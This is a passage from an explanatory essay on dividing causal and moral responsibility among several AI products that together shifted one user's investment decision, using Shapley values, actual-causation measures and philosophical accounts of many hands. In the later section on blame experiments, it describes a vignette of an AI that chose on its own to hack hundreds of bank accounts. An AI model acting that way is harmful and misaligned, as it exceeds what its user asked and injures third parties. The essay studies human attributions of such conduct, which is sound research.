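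How much AI advice changes a person's belief also depends on what they believed at the start. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation. People who already held an extreme belief hardly changed it when the AI agreed with them, but changed it more when the AI disagreed. Because people can answer many separate questions, the researchers could also look for patterns within individuals. An investigator could give Dana a hundred small, unrelated questions with AI advice. This would show how readily Dana follows such advice in general, but not what happened during the six months.

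A randomised experiment can still support a limited conclusion about Dana. Suppose rating changes in each group follow a bell curve with an SD of 12 points. Ratings would then rise by 30 points or more for about 2.3% of people with none of the products, and for half of people with all three, whose average rise is 30. So of every 1,000 people with all three products, about 500 would have a rise that large, and at most about 23 of those 500 would have had it anyway. If Dana is like the others in that group of 500, there is at least a 95% chance that Dana's rating wouldn't have risen by 30 points without the products.

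The same calculation works for each product. Without the assistant, the average rise would be 16 points and about 12% of people would rise by 30 or more, so there is at least a 76% chance that Dana's rise depended on the assistant. The minimum chance is about 82% for the recommender and 50% for the companion. These figures add up to more than 100% because a rise can depend on several products at once. They cover only whether Dana would have risen by at least 30 points, not how many of those points each product caused.

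## Dividing a joint effect among the systems

Half of the 24 points that the three products caused appeared only when Dana used two or more of them, so the table of combinations doesn't show how many points belong to each product. Several rules can divide the total, but they use different rows of the table and give different answers.

### Removing one system at a time

The leave-one-out rule sets each product's share equal to its leave-one-out effect, which is 14 points for the assistant, 16 for the recommender and 8 for the companion. These shares add up to 38 points, 14 more than the joint effect of 24.

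The excess comes from the interaction effects. Combining the assistant and the recommender adds 6 points, and those 6 disappear if Dana gives up either one, so the rule counts them twice. It also counts the points added by the other two pairs twice, and it counts the last 2 points three times because they need all three products.

Each figure still correctly gives the effect of removing one product. But adding two figures doesn't predict what would happen if Dana gave up both products. Without the assistant and the companion, the rise would shrink by 18 points (from 24 to 6), not by 14 + 8 = 22. An investigator could scale all three figures down to add up to 24, but then they would no longer predict the effect of removing anything.

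### Averaging over every order of joining

The Shapley value avoids the double counting. It treats Dana as taking up the products one at a time and credits each product with the points it adds. The last product would get the most bonuses, so the rule averages each product's credit over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Assistant adds | Recommender adds | Companion adds |
|---|---|---|---|
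| Assistant, recommender, companion | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Assistant, companion, recommender | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Recommender, assistant, companion | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Recommender, companion, assistant | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Companion, assistant, recommender | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Companion, recommender, assistant | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 8.67 | 10.67 | 4.67 |

Every row adds up to 24, so the averages do too. The general formula for the share of product i is:

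share of i = sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of products, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the number of points the group causes. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction in the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the products in S join before i. For the assistant, it is 1/3 when nothing has joined yet, 1/6 when only the recommender has, 1/6 when only the companion has, and 1/3 when both have:

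(1/3 × 4) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 6) + (1/3 × 14) = 8.67

A quicker method gives the same result. Each product keeps its solo effect, and the products that create a bonus split it equally. The assistant keeps its 4 points, half of the 6 it creates with the recommender, half of the 2 it creates with the companion, and a third of the 2 that all three create together. Its total is 4 + 3 + 1 + 0.67 = 8.67 points.

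Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies a short list of axioms, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* states formally. In Dana's case they amount to four requirements:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the joint effect, 24 points.
- Symmetry: two products that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a product that never adds anything, such as Dana's weather app, gets zero.
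- Additivity: if the investigator divides the rise in the first three months and the rise in the last three separately, each product's two shares add up to its share of the whole.

Additivity is the least obvious of these, and without it other rules become possible. For example, dividing the 24 points in proportion to the solo effects would give the assistant 8, the recommender 12 and the companion 4. Someone might prefer this because the recommender had a larger effect on its own and so perhaps should get more of the bonuses.

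Roger Myerson gave a different argument for Shapley's rule in 1980, based on how much participants add to one another's shares. If Dana had never used the assistant, the companion's share would have been 3 instead of 4.67. If Dana had never used the companion, the assistant's share would have been 7 instead of 8.67. Each product adds 1.67 points to the other's share, so neither company can complain that its product adds more than it gets back. The two amounts are equal in the same way for every pair of systems.

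### When the outcome is a decision

Suppose we want to explain why Dana invested, and that Dana invests if the combined push is at least 10 points. The assistant and recommender would have been enough together, with 16 points, and so would the recommender and companion, with exactly 10. The assistant and companion would have fallen short with 8, and no product would have been enough alone. *Simple Games* (Shapley, 1954) studies games of this kind, in which every group either wins outright or is powerless.

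The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The recommender passes this "but-for" test, because Dana would not have invested without it. The assistant and the companion each fail, because Dana would still have invested if only that one had been missing. But the recommender alone would not have led Dana to invest, so it seems wrong to say that nothing else contributed.

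Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by testing a candidate cause under altered circumstances. Their definition of actual causation, in simplified form, has three conditions. The cause and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the cause must prevent the outcome, if necessary after changing some other facts too. And the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so Dana's sneezing while reading a reply is not part of it. The assistant now qualifies because, when Dana doesn't use the companion, removing the assistant cuts the push from 16 to 6 and Dana doesn't invest. The companion also qualifies, because removing it prevents the investment when Dana doesn't use the assistant.

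Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the candidate cause. For the recommender, k is 0, so its degree is 1. For the assistant and the companion, k is 1, so each has a degree of 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter's degree is 1.

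These numbers measure how close each participant came to being decisive. They aren't shares of the effect, and in Dana's case they add up to 2. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Someone who casts the only vote in an election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the 100 people on the winning side of a 100–99 vote. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that the degree also depends only on the smallest set of changes, not on how many such sets there are.

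It also doesn't account for the size of each system's effect. The assistant and companion both get 1/2, although the assistant's solo effect is twice as large. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving participants weights and dividing a participant's weight by the total weight of everything that has to change, including the participant. With the solo effects as weights, the assistant would get 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 2/3, the companion would get 1/3, and the recommender would stay at 1.

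Weights make no difference when removing one contribution would prevent the outcome without any other change. This is true of the example that Chockler and Halpern use to introduce weights. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999, and another dumps 100. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so the formula gives both people a responsibility of 1, with or without weights.

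The Shapley–Shubik index does divide the outcome. It is the Shapley value of a yes-or-no game, and it gives each product a share equal to the proportion of joining orders in which its arrival turns a no into a yes. The recommender does this in four of the six orders, whenever it joins second or last. The assistant and the companion each do it in one order, joining second after the recommender. The shares are therefore 2/3 for the recommender and 1/6 for each of the others. Shapley's original axioms don't single out this index for every class of yes-or-no game, but *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* shows that they do once one of them is modified.

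A small measurement error can greatly change the results for a yes-or-no outcome. The recommender and companion together reach the threshold of 10 points exactly. If their true figure were 9, the companion could no longer make a difference in any combination. Its degree of responsibility would fall from 1/2 to 0, and the assistant's would rise from 1/2 to 1. The index would change to 1/2 for the assistant, 1/2 for the recommender and 0 for the companion. The same error would change each product's Shapley share of the 24 points by at most a third of a point. Nobody could measure these effects to the nearest point, so the investigator should divide the points where possible and use the yes-or-no rules only for a decision that Dana really made.

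### When either system would have been enough

Suppose the assistant and an AI search engine both tell Dana that the investment has a tax advantage. Either one alone would raise Dana's rating by 10 points, and both together still raise it by 10. This is overdetermination, in which more than one cause is sufficient to produce the outcome.

Leave-one-out gives both systems zero, because the rating would still have risen by 10 points without either one. Each company could therefore truthfully report that withdrawing its product would have made no difference. The Shapley value gives each system 5 points, the average of the 10 it adds if it joins first and the 0 it adds if it joins second. If 10 points are enough to make Dana invest, each system has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

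Overdetermination may be common among products that share a foundation model, because they are more likely to make the same argument. An investigator who relies on leave-one-out tests should therefore also remove products in groups, starting with those that seem to run on the same model. In this example, removing both systems would reveal the missing 10 points.

The rules disagree more when one system acts before the other. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a detailed enough causal model, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not, so Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's degree is 1 if the analyst allows a world in which she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses. Otherwise, it is 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014),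 a later restatement, also makes Suzy's degree depend on which settings the model allows.

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) object to treating Suzy and Billy differently. They argue that if two assassins shot the same person without knowing about each other, we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

This is persuasive for judging conduct, but less so for reconstructing what happened to Dana. If Dana learned about the tax advantage from the assistant in January and read it again in the search engine's answer in March, the January reply produced the belief. But a belief, unlike a broken bottle, can fade. The March answer may have kept Dana's rating up when it would otherwise have fallen, and in that case it deserves some of the credit. A rating taken just before the March answer would help settle whether it did.

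### Who counts as a participant

So far each product has counted as one participant. Suppose instead that one company owns both the assistant and the companion, and the investigator counts the two products as one participant. The participants can then join in only two orders. The recommender adds 6 points if it joins first and 16 if it joins last, so its share rises from 10.67 to 11. The company's share is 13, down from the 13.33 its two products had in total when counted separately.

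The difference comes from the last 2 points, which need all three products. Those points are split into thirds among three participants but in half between two. A company could therefore change its share slightly by merging products or splitting one into several, without changing anything Dana saw.

The effect is larger for the yes-or-no outcome and goes in the opposite direction. Neither the company's two products nor the recommender can make Dana invest without the other. Each participant therefore gets 1/2, so the recommender's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

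Adding participants changes the shares even more. Suppose the assistant and companion run on the same foundation model, and neither could influence Dana without it. If the model's supplier counts as a fourth participant, the shares become 5.17 for the assistant, 9.17 for the recommender, 2.83 for the companion and 6.83 for the supplier. Although the recommender doesn't use the model, it loses 1.5 points because it now shares its bonuses with one more participant. One could also add Dana, since no product can influence someone who never opens it. With Dana and the three products as participants, Dana would get 9.83 points, the largest share.

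All of these answers follow from the same facts, and the most useful one depends on who could act on it. If a regulator can give orders only to companies, it makes sense to count companies. If the aim is to decide whether to correct the foundation model, its supplier has to be a participant. If the aim is to compare the systems, including Dana makes little sense, because Dana is the person whose change needs explaining.

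### Actions in sequence and outcomes that involve chance

The table treats each product as on or off for six months, but Dana's products acted thousands of times and often responded to what had already happened. Suppose the recommender shows Dana a persuasive video on Monday and would otherwise have shown it on Tuesday. Removing Monday's video changes nothing, because Tuesday's would replace it. The but-for test then produces a strange joint cause, which consists of showing the video on Monday and not showing it on Tuesday.

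Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this problem with an assassin who has two chances to poison a glass of water and skips the second if the water is already poisoned. They solve it by letting an action be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Tuesday's choice fails this test because it depended on Monday's, so it becomes a background condition and Monday's video is the cause.

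They also found that under a version of Chockler and Halpern's rule, persistence can lower a system's degree of responsibility. The recommender would get 1 if it would have stopped after Monday, but only 1/2 if it would have tried again on Tuesday. Triantafyllou and colleagues' own rule gives it 1 in both cases, so a company can't reduce its product's degree of responsibility by making the product more persistent. They tested their definitions on simulated players of a card game. The largest total change that the corrections made to the players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

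Knowledge can matter as well as order. Baier, Funke and Majumdar describe a prisoner who dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Before anyone acts, their method gives guard 3 a responsibility of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, the same figures as in Dana's yes-or-no case. Suppose guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 doesn't fire, and guard 3, who has seen all this, fires. Guard 3 gets all the responsibility if the standard is who could knowingly have prevented the death. But if guard 3 fired only because guard 1 had loaded the other gun, a purely causal standard gives guards 1 and 3 a responsibility of 1/2 each.

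Dana's recommender was a little like guard 3, because it responded to a curiosity that the assistant had helped to create. A causal standard might therefore give the assistant some credit for the recommender's later videos. Under the knowledge standard, probably no single company would be responsible, since none had a record of the combined influence. But Baier, Funke and Majumdar let the members of a group pool what they know. If the three companies could have prevented the outcome only by combining their records, the group would be responsible and each company would get 1/3 of the responsibility.

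Dividing a joint effect is also harder when the outcome was likely but not certain. Mu and Najib (2026) apply the Shapley formula to an outcome's probability in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If both had braked, the car with the better grip would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the other 60% of the time. The chance of a crash would then have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the increase to divide between the cars is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. If only the car with the better grip had braked, the chance would have been 0.2, and if only the other had braked, it would have been 0.6.

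car with the better grip: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car with the worse grip: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The car with the better grip gets more because braking would have been more likely to work.

When the method leaves an agent out of a group, it assumes, unusually, that the agent does whatever makes the outcome least likely. For Dana, this would mean comparing the real assistant with one that did everything it could to talk Dana out of investing, rather than with no assistant. Suppose Dana uses only the assistant and the recommender and has a 60% chance of investing. The chance would be 45% without the assistant, 35% without the recommender, and 30% without either. The assistant's share is then 10 percentage points and the recommender's is 20.

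Suppose that an assistant that tried hard to dissuade Dana from investing would have cut the chance to 30%, a recommender that did the same would have cut it to 20%, and both together would have cut it to 10%. The assistant's share then rises to 20 points and the recommender's to 30. This baseline suits cars, which ought to avoid a crash, but it suits Dana's case less well because it assumes that investing is bad and that neutral products should have tried to stop it.

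Mu and Najib correctly prove that their shares add up to the total, that equal contributors get equal shares, and that agents who contribute nothing get zero. But an agent's share can fall when the outcome becomes broader, although they say it never does. Suppose the recommender's push alone makes Dana buy a small stake, and adding the assistant's push makes it a large one. For the outcome "Dana buys a large stake", each system gets 1/2. For the broader outcome "Dana buys a stake of any size", the recommender gets 1 and the assistant gets 0. An investigator therefore has to settle the wording of the outcome before dividing it.

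The model also assumes that each agent acts only on the current state. Dana's recommender relies on months of viewing history, so the investigator would have to include that history in the state, which would make the model very large.

### Blame, baselines and the number of combinations

A system's causal share of an effect is different from its share of the blame. Sander Beckers, who proposes a definition of moral responsibility for AI systems, notes that such responsibility usually requires that the action cause the outcome and that the agent have had some awareness of the possible moral consequences. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions.

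Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought the live bullet was equally likely to be in any of the ten guns, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, suppose the companion's developer reasonably thought there was a 10% chance of a case like Dana's, where the companion's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and expected it to be 0 otherwise. The degree of blame would then be 0.05. A jury's percentages may differ from both measures, since they can reflect how badly each party behaved.

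Shares also depend on the baseline, which could be Dana using each product a little less instead of not using it at all. The survey by Baier, Funke and colleagues describes a continuous version of the Shapley value, which follows a path from the baseline to the actual amounts of use and adds up each participant's contribution along the way. Suppose the amounts of assistant and recommender use, x and y, each run from 0 to 1, and together they cause 4x + 6y + 6xy points. Full use of both causes 16 points. If both amounts grow at the same rate, the assistant gets 7 points and the recommender gets 9. If Dana reaches full use of the assistant before starting to use the recommender, they get 4 and 12. Dana's records could show which path is closer to what happened, but when there is no natural zero, someone still has to choose the baseline.

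The number of combinations doubles with each added system. Three systems have 8, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. If a predictive model supplies the estimates, the investigator can average over a random sample of the orders in which systems can be added, instead of all of them. With twenty systems, 100 orders would require estimates for fewer than 2,000 combinations.

An experiment needs a separate group of people for every combination it tests, so it has to test fewer combinations. Testing ten systems alone, in every pair, all together and with none present would take 57 groups. This would miss bonuses that need three or more systems, which in Dana's case are worth 2 of the 24 points. A cruder method tests only each system alone, all of them together and none, then splits the whole interaction effect equally among them. This would take only 12 groups for ten systems. In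 Dana's case it would give the assistant 8 points, the recommender 10 and the companion 6, which is fairly close to the Shapley shares.

The extra groups add some precision. If each group's average has an independent standard error of 2 points, a leave-one-out effect has a standard error of 2.8 points, because it is the difference between two averages. A Shapley share has a standard error of about 1.5 points, because it combines the averages of all eight groups, and some of their errors cancel.

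### Matching the rule to the question

| Question | Rule | Assistant | Recommender | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would this product have done alone? | Solo effect | 4 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| How much smaller would the rise have been without it? | Leave-one-out | 14 points | 16 points | 8 points |
| How can we divide the whole rise with nothing left over? | Shapley value | 8.67 points | 10.67 points | 4.67 points |
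| How close was it to being decisive when Dana invested? | Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| How can we divide the power to make Dana invest? | Shapley–Shubik index | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Leave-one-out is the right rule if Dana wants to know which product to give up and won't replace it with something similar. Someone who has to divide the cost of advising Dana, or compare the companies' contributions, needs shares that add up to the total, and the Shapley value is the best-supported way to calculate them.

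The investigator should name the rule and the participants before calculating any shares, because the companies have reasons to prefer different choices. The assistant's share of the total is 36% under the Shapley value and 17% under the Shapley–Shubik index, while the recommender's is 44% and 67%, respectively.

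## Who is morally responsible when each contribution is small

Dividing an effect into shares doesn't tell people what they ought to do. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, shows this with an example. A hundred miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform to raise a lift, and four are on their way. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people alone. Dividing the hundred lives equally would credit the fifth person with twenty, so joining looks better than saving ten. But the four would save the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, the other ten people die needlessly.

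Blame usually requires a harm, and so far Dana might be glad of the change. Suppose instead that Dana invests $20,000 and loses half of it. After reviewing the six months with an independent adviser, Dana rejects the enthusiasm that led to the decision. None of the three companies lied to Dana or wanted Dana to invest.

### Many hands and harmless torturers

Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected the usual solutions of hierarchical and collective responsibility, and instead asked whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they had an excuse.

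Dana's case is harder in one respect, because the three companies have no common superior and never made a joint decision. Each product's behavior also results from many contributions. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that when a model refuses a request, its training data, the rankings used in training and its written principles all contribute, and none of them could have produced the refusal alone. The same is probably true of the companion's warmth.

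Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Dana's case could be one of fragmented responsibility. The assistant's developer might be responsible for the assistant's failure to mention the withdrawal fee, and the companion's developer for the companion encouraging Dana without ever asking whether Dana could afford a loss.

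Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers avoids the complications of an organisation. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as before.

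Both methods have a counterpart in Dana's case. The video company made 10,800 recommendations to one person, so it can't excuse their total effect by saying that each was trivial. The three companies together are more like the Harmless Torturers, because removing any one product would have made Dana's rise 8 to 16 points smaller, and a single pair of ratings can't reliably detect a change of less than 16.6. Bloom and Jordan (2018) made a similar comparison in the New York Times, writing that one ugly remark about someone on Facebook may do little damage, but a thousand likes and several hundred mocking comments could crush them.

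The torturers, however, know exactly what they are doing, and Dana's companies don't.

### If nobody made a noticeable difference

Parfit argues that people can be responsible for an outcome even if none of them made a noticeable difference to it. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart shared by a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If unnoticeable effects were no effects at all, raising each man's share from a tenth of a pint to a full pint would relieve nobody's thirst. The same assumption would imply that 240 exposures, each raising Dana's rating by a tenth of a point, changed nothing, although together they would raise it by 24 points.

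The no-difference argument also fails when each cause is large enough to produce the harm alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, describe two factories that dump a pollutant. If each dumps 10 kilograms and both loads are needed to kill the fish, either factory could have saved them by not dumping. If each dumps 20 kilograms, enough to kill the fish on its own, neither factory could have saved them, so a simple but-for test holds neither responsible even though both polluted more.

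Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues against the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it cleared one person, it would clear each of the others in turn. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

Companies have a further reason to take small effects seriously. Parfit argues that nobody should ignore a tiny risk that they take many times, as nuclear reactor designers take one with each component. Suppose the companion has 100 million users and, for each user, a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to a loss like Dana's. The developer should then expect it to contribute to about 1,000 such losses.

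### Taking part in a harm

Parfit argues instead that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal. The victim would have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but the rule leaves out Astaire because the two gunmen could have prevented the death without him.

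If Dana needs a push of at least 10 points to invest, only the video company is responsible under this rule, as under the but-for test, even though the recommender wouldn't have been enough by itself. The rule works for the gunmen, whose acts duplicate each other, but not for products that strengthen one another's effects.

For Parfit's principle to apply to the Harmless Torturers, each torturer must also know how the acts combine and believe that enough of the others will act. Dana's companies don't meet this condition, so the principle doesn't imply that they acted wrongly.

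McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, doubts that belonging to a group matters at all. Suppose a thousand people are each about to suffer 999 simultaneous insect bites, and a lone torturer knowingly gives each of them one more pain of the same size. McMahan thinks this is just as wrong as joining 999 other torturers. Parfit moved towards this view in a later printing of his book, asking why it should matter whether someone's partner in causing harm is a person or nature.

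McMahan argues that the total pain someone causes doesn't explain the wrong either. If a thousand people each gave a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims, with no victim in common, each would cause as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer but would act less wrongly, because nobody would end up in agony. The Harmless Torturers act more wrongly because each knowingly adds to a very great harm to particular people.

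This account suits Dana's case better than Parfit's does, because the companies never collaborated and some of the other influences on Dana may have been friends or newspapers. It also implies that knowingly giving a small push to someone close to a ruinous decision is worse than giving the same push to someone who isn't.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that appeals to participation need a more basic explanation of how one person's act can matter to the outcome. That explanation is fairly easy to give for Dana's products, since removing any of them would have made the rise smaller. It would be harder to give if two assistants had made the same argument and either one would have been enough.

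### What a provider has to find out

Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so a company cannot excuse itself by choosing to stay ignorant. Nor can executives plead ignorance if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, even if they did not foresee a particular mistake by a particular employee.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) build a similar standard into a formal model in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They object that methods based on Shapley values tend to give more blame to whoever contributes more, and they judge each party by what it ought to have known. In their model, an AI decides a case when it is confident and otherwise refers it to a human. If the AI gets a case wrong without referring it, they hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible even if the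 human would also have got it wrong, because the AI should have considered asking for help.

On this standard, the companion's developer could be at fault for having no way to notice that a user was drifting towards a large financial risk, even if Dana would have ignored a warning. The developer could reply that its product is for friendship, not financial advice. That is reasonable for a passing remark, but much less so after dozens of conversations about the same investment.

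A provider can't reasonably be expected to identify every other system Dana uses, because that would mean collecting the combined record that could help someone manipulate Dana again. But it can learn how its product affects people who use several systems. It could ask volunteers which other products they use, and test its own product on people who already use an assistant and a recommender. It should also respond to what users tell it. If Dana writes that "everything I see says the same thing", the companion has the relevant information without any surveillance.

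Such a test may even cost less than the usual one. Detecting the companion's 8-point effect on people who also use the other two products would take only about 35 people per group, compared with 565 for its effect on people who use nothing else, assuming ratings vary equally among both kinds of users. If most of a large company's users also relied on other AI products, and it tested only people who use nothing else, it would have a poor excuse for not knowing how its product affects most of its users.

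A provider's duty to investigate should also depend on the stakes. Thompson says standards of negligence should reflect the social importance of the outcome and how well blame would deter others. This supports more testing on the topics of savings, health and self-harm than on gardening.

### Who can prevent a repeat

Thompson thinks the harm can exceed anything the people at fault did wrong, even after each has taken their share of the blame. He therefore turns to what he calls prospective design responsibility, which gives particular people the job of watching for faults in an organisation's structure and either correcting them or recommending changes. If they neglect that job, it is clear who is to blame for the next failure.

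These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because people often get inside knowledge from friends in the organisation. In Dana's case, the companies have the knowledge but aren't independent. A regulator would be independent but would need the legal power to demand the companies' scores.

A company that can prevent a harm isn't necessarily guilty of it. The maker of Dana's phone may be best placed to detect the influence of all three products, although it caused none of the rise. It would be fair to ask the maker for help, but not to blame it for what happened before anyone asked.

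Focusing on the future can also be a way to avoid awkward questions about the past. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and Thompson argues that this made its report a poorer guide for later officials. He wants investigators to separate individual errors from structural defects first. For Dana, this means checking whether anyone ignored an internal warning before concluding that the companies' actions just combined unluckily.

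### Faults without a wrongdoer

If the assistant's developer had hidden the withdrawal fee to please a sponsor, it would have wronged Dana, who could complain about that company. This would be an interactional wrong, something one party does to another. A structural fault lies in the way many acts and rules combine, even though each is acceptable on its own. In this case, each product responds to Dana's interests, and nobody has the job of checking the combined effect of those responses.

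If the fault is purely structural, no company owes Dana an admission of guilt, and punishing one would be unfair. But the loss is still bad, and there is still a reason to change the arrangement. Iris Marion Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, bases the responsibility to change such arrangements on people's connection to the social processes that produce injustice. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes this responsibility as political rather than moral or legal. Buying clothes made in a sweatshop is not morally wrong, but the buyer shares a responsibility to work with others against the conditions there.

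In Dana's case, this would include the three companies, the supplier of any shared model and perhaps the users. Spreading responsibility this widely may lead nobody to act, which Thompson also sees as a danger of blaming everyone. Somebody therefore has to turn the shared responsibility into specific tasks.

Dana can't decide alone which product design would be better. Products that resisted a user's growing enthusiasm might have saved Dana $10,000, but they would also have obstructed people who had thought carefully about the risk. Nobody has a personal right to either design, so the public should debate the choice.

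Companies can also become culpable for a structural fault once they know about it. Suppose the investigator shows the three companies how their products combined, and there is an easy remedy, such as occasionally prompting users to look at the case against investing. A company that refuses to consider the remedy can no longer claim ignorance when another user like Dana loses money.

### Dana's own choices

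Dana asked the questions, watched the videos and moved the money. The assistant had explained the risks accurately, so Dana can't claim to have thought the investment was safe. But Dana didn't know how their appetite for that risk had grown.

Any responsibility Dana bears need not reduce the companies' responsibility. When a rescue needs all four people, Parfit is willing to say that each saves a hundred lives with the help of the others. Similarly, Dana and a negligent company could each be fully responsible for a loss that wouldn't have happened without both of them. A larger share for one has to mean a smaller share for another only when someone divides the cost.

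Dana's choices weaken the case against the companies if those choices show that Dana had knowledge or control that the companies lacked. But the products may have prompted many of Dana's later questions, and treating those questions as entirely free would count the products' influence as evidence against Dana. If Dana had gone through the full record in the fifth month, heard the best case against investing and invested anyway, most of the responsibility would be Dana's.

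*The Conscience Fallacy* cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator with little control takes the blame for an automated system's failure. Dana could easily end up taking such blame, because the companies' logs record every click as the user's choice and don't record the systems' combined influence.

### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how British and American participants assign responsibility. Participants read about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after contact with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

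In the first experiment, which had 50 participants, Brown asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. On average, participants rated the AI 80.4 for causing the losses and Brown 42.2. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions.

| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
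| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The third experiment swapped the roles. A human who chose to hack the accounts after an AI asked for money received an average blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

In the fourth, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored worrying safety tests or never run them. Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had asked only for money. In that version, participants rated the developer about as high as the AI for causing the losses, although the developer's part came much earlier.

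The fifth experiment is the most relevant to Dana. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average rating for causing the losses was 25, compared with 51 among earlier participants who read about a single AI. The user's request was just as innocent in both versions. People might therefore judge Dana more leniently after reading about three products than after reading about "AI", even if the facts were the same.

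All five experiments described a sudden crime and spelled out each party's role. None involved gradual influence, separate companies or a user who was also the victim, so we can't use the results to predict how people would judge Dana's case.

Better numbers couldn't settle who is morally responsible. Carro and Lagnado say their work describes people's judgements and doesn't prescribe any. If splitting an AI into two parts halves the responsibility rating people give its user, at least one of the two ratings probably reflects the description more than the user's conduct. People's tendency to blame humans more than AIs could reflect a real difference in autonomy or a prejudice, and asking more people wouldn't reveal which.

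Participants also blamed the AI itself, which can't repay Dana. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to have any force, and suggests finding ways to hold an AI, or an associated entity such as its owner, accountable. Its main concern is agents with no identifiable owner, but each of Dana's products has a company behind it that can answer questions and change the design. Blaming the software would mostly distract from the people who can change it.

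## How courts divide liability among several platforms

Courts decide whether each defendant broke a legal duty, whether the breach contributed to the harm, and how much the defendant must pay. These questions are narrower than who is morally to blame. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided them in K.G.M. v. Meta, the case of a young woman who had grown up using several platforms built around recommenders. The case is a useful comparison for Dana's, although it concerned compulsive use and mental health, not changed beliefs.

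### One plaintiff and four companies

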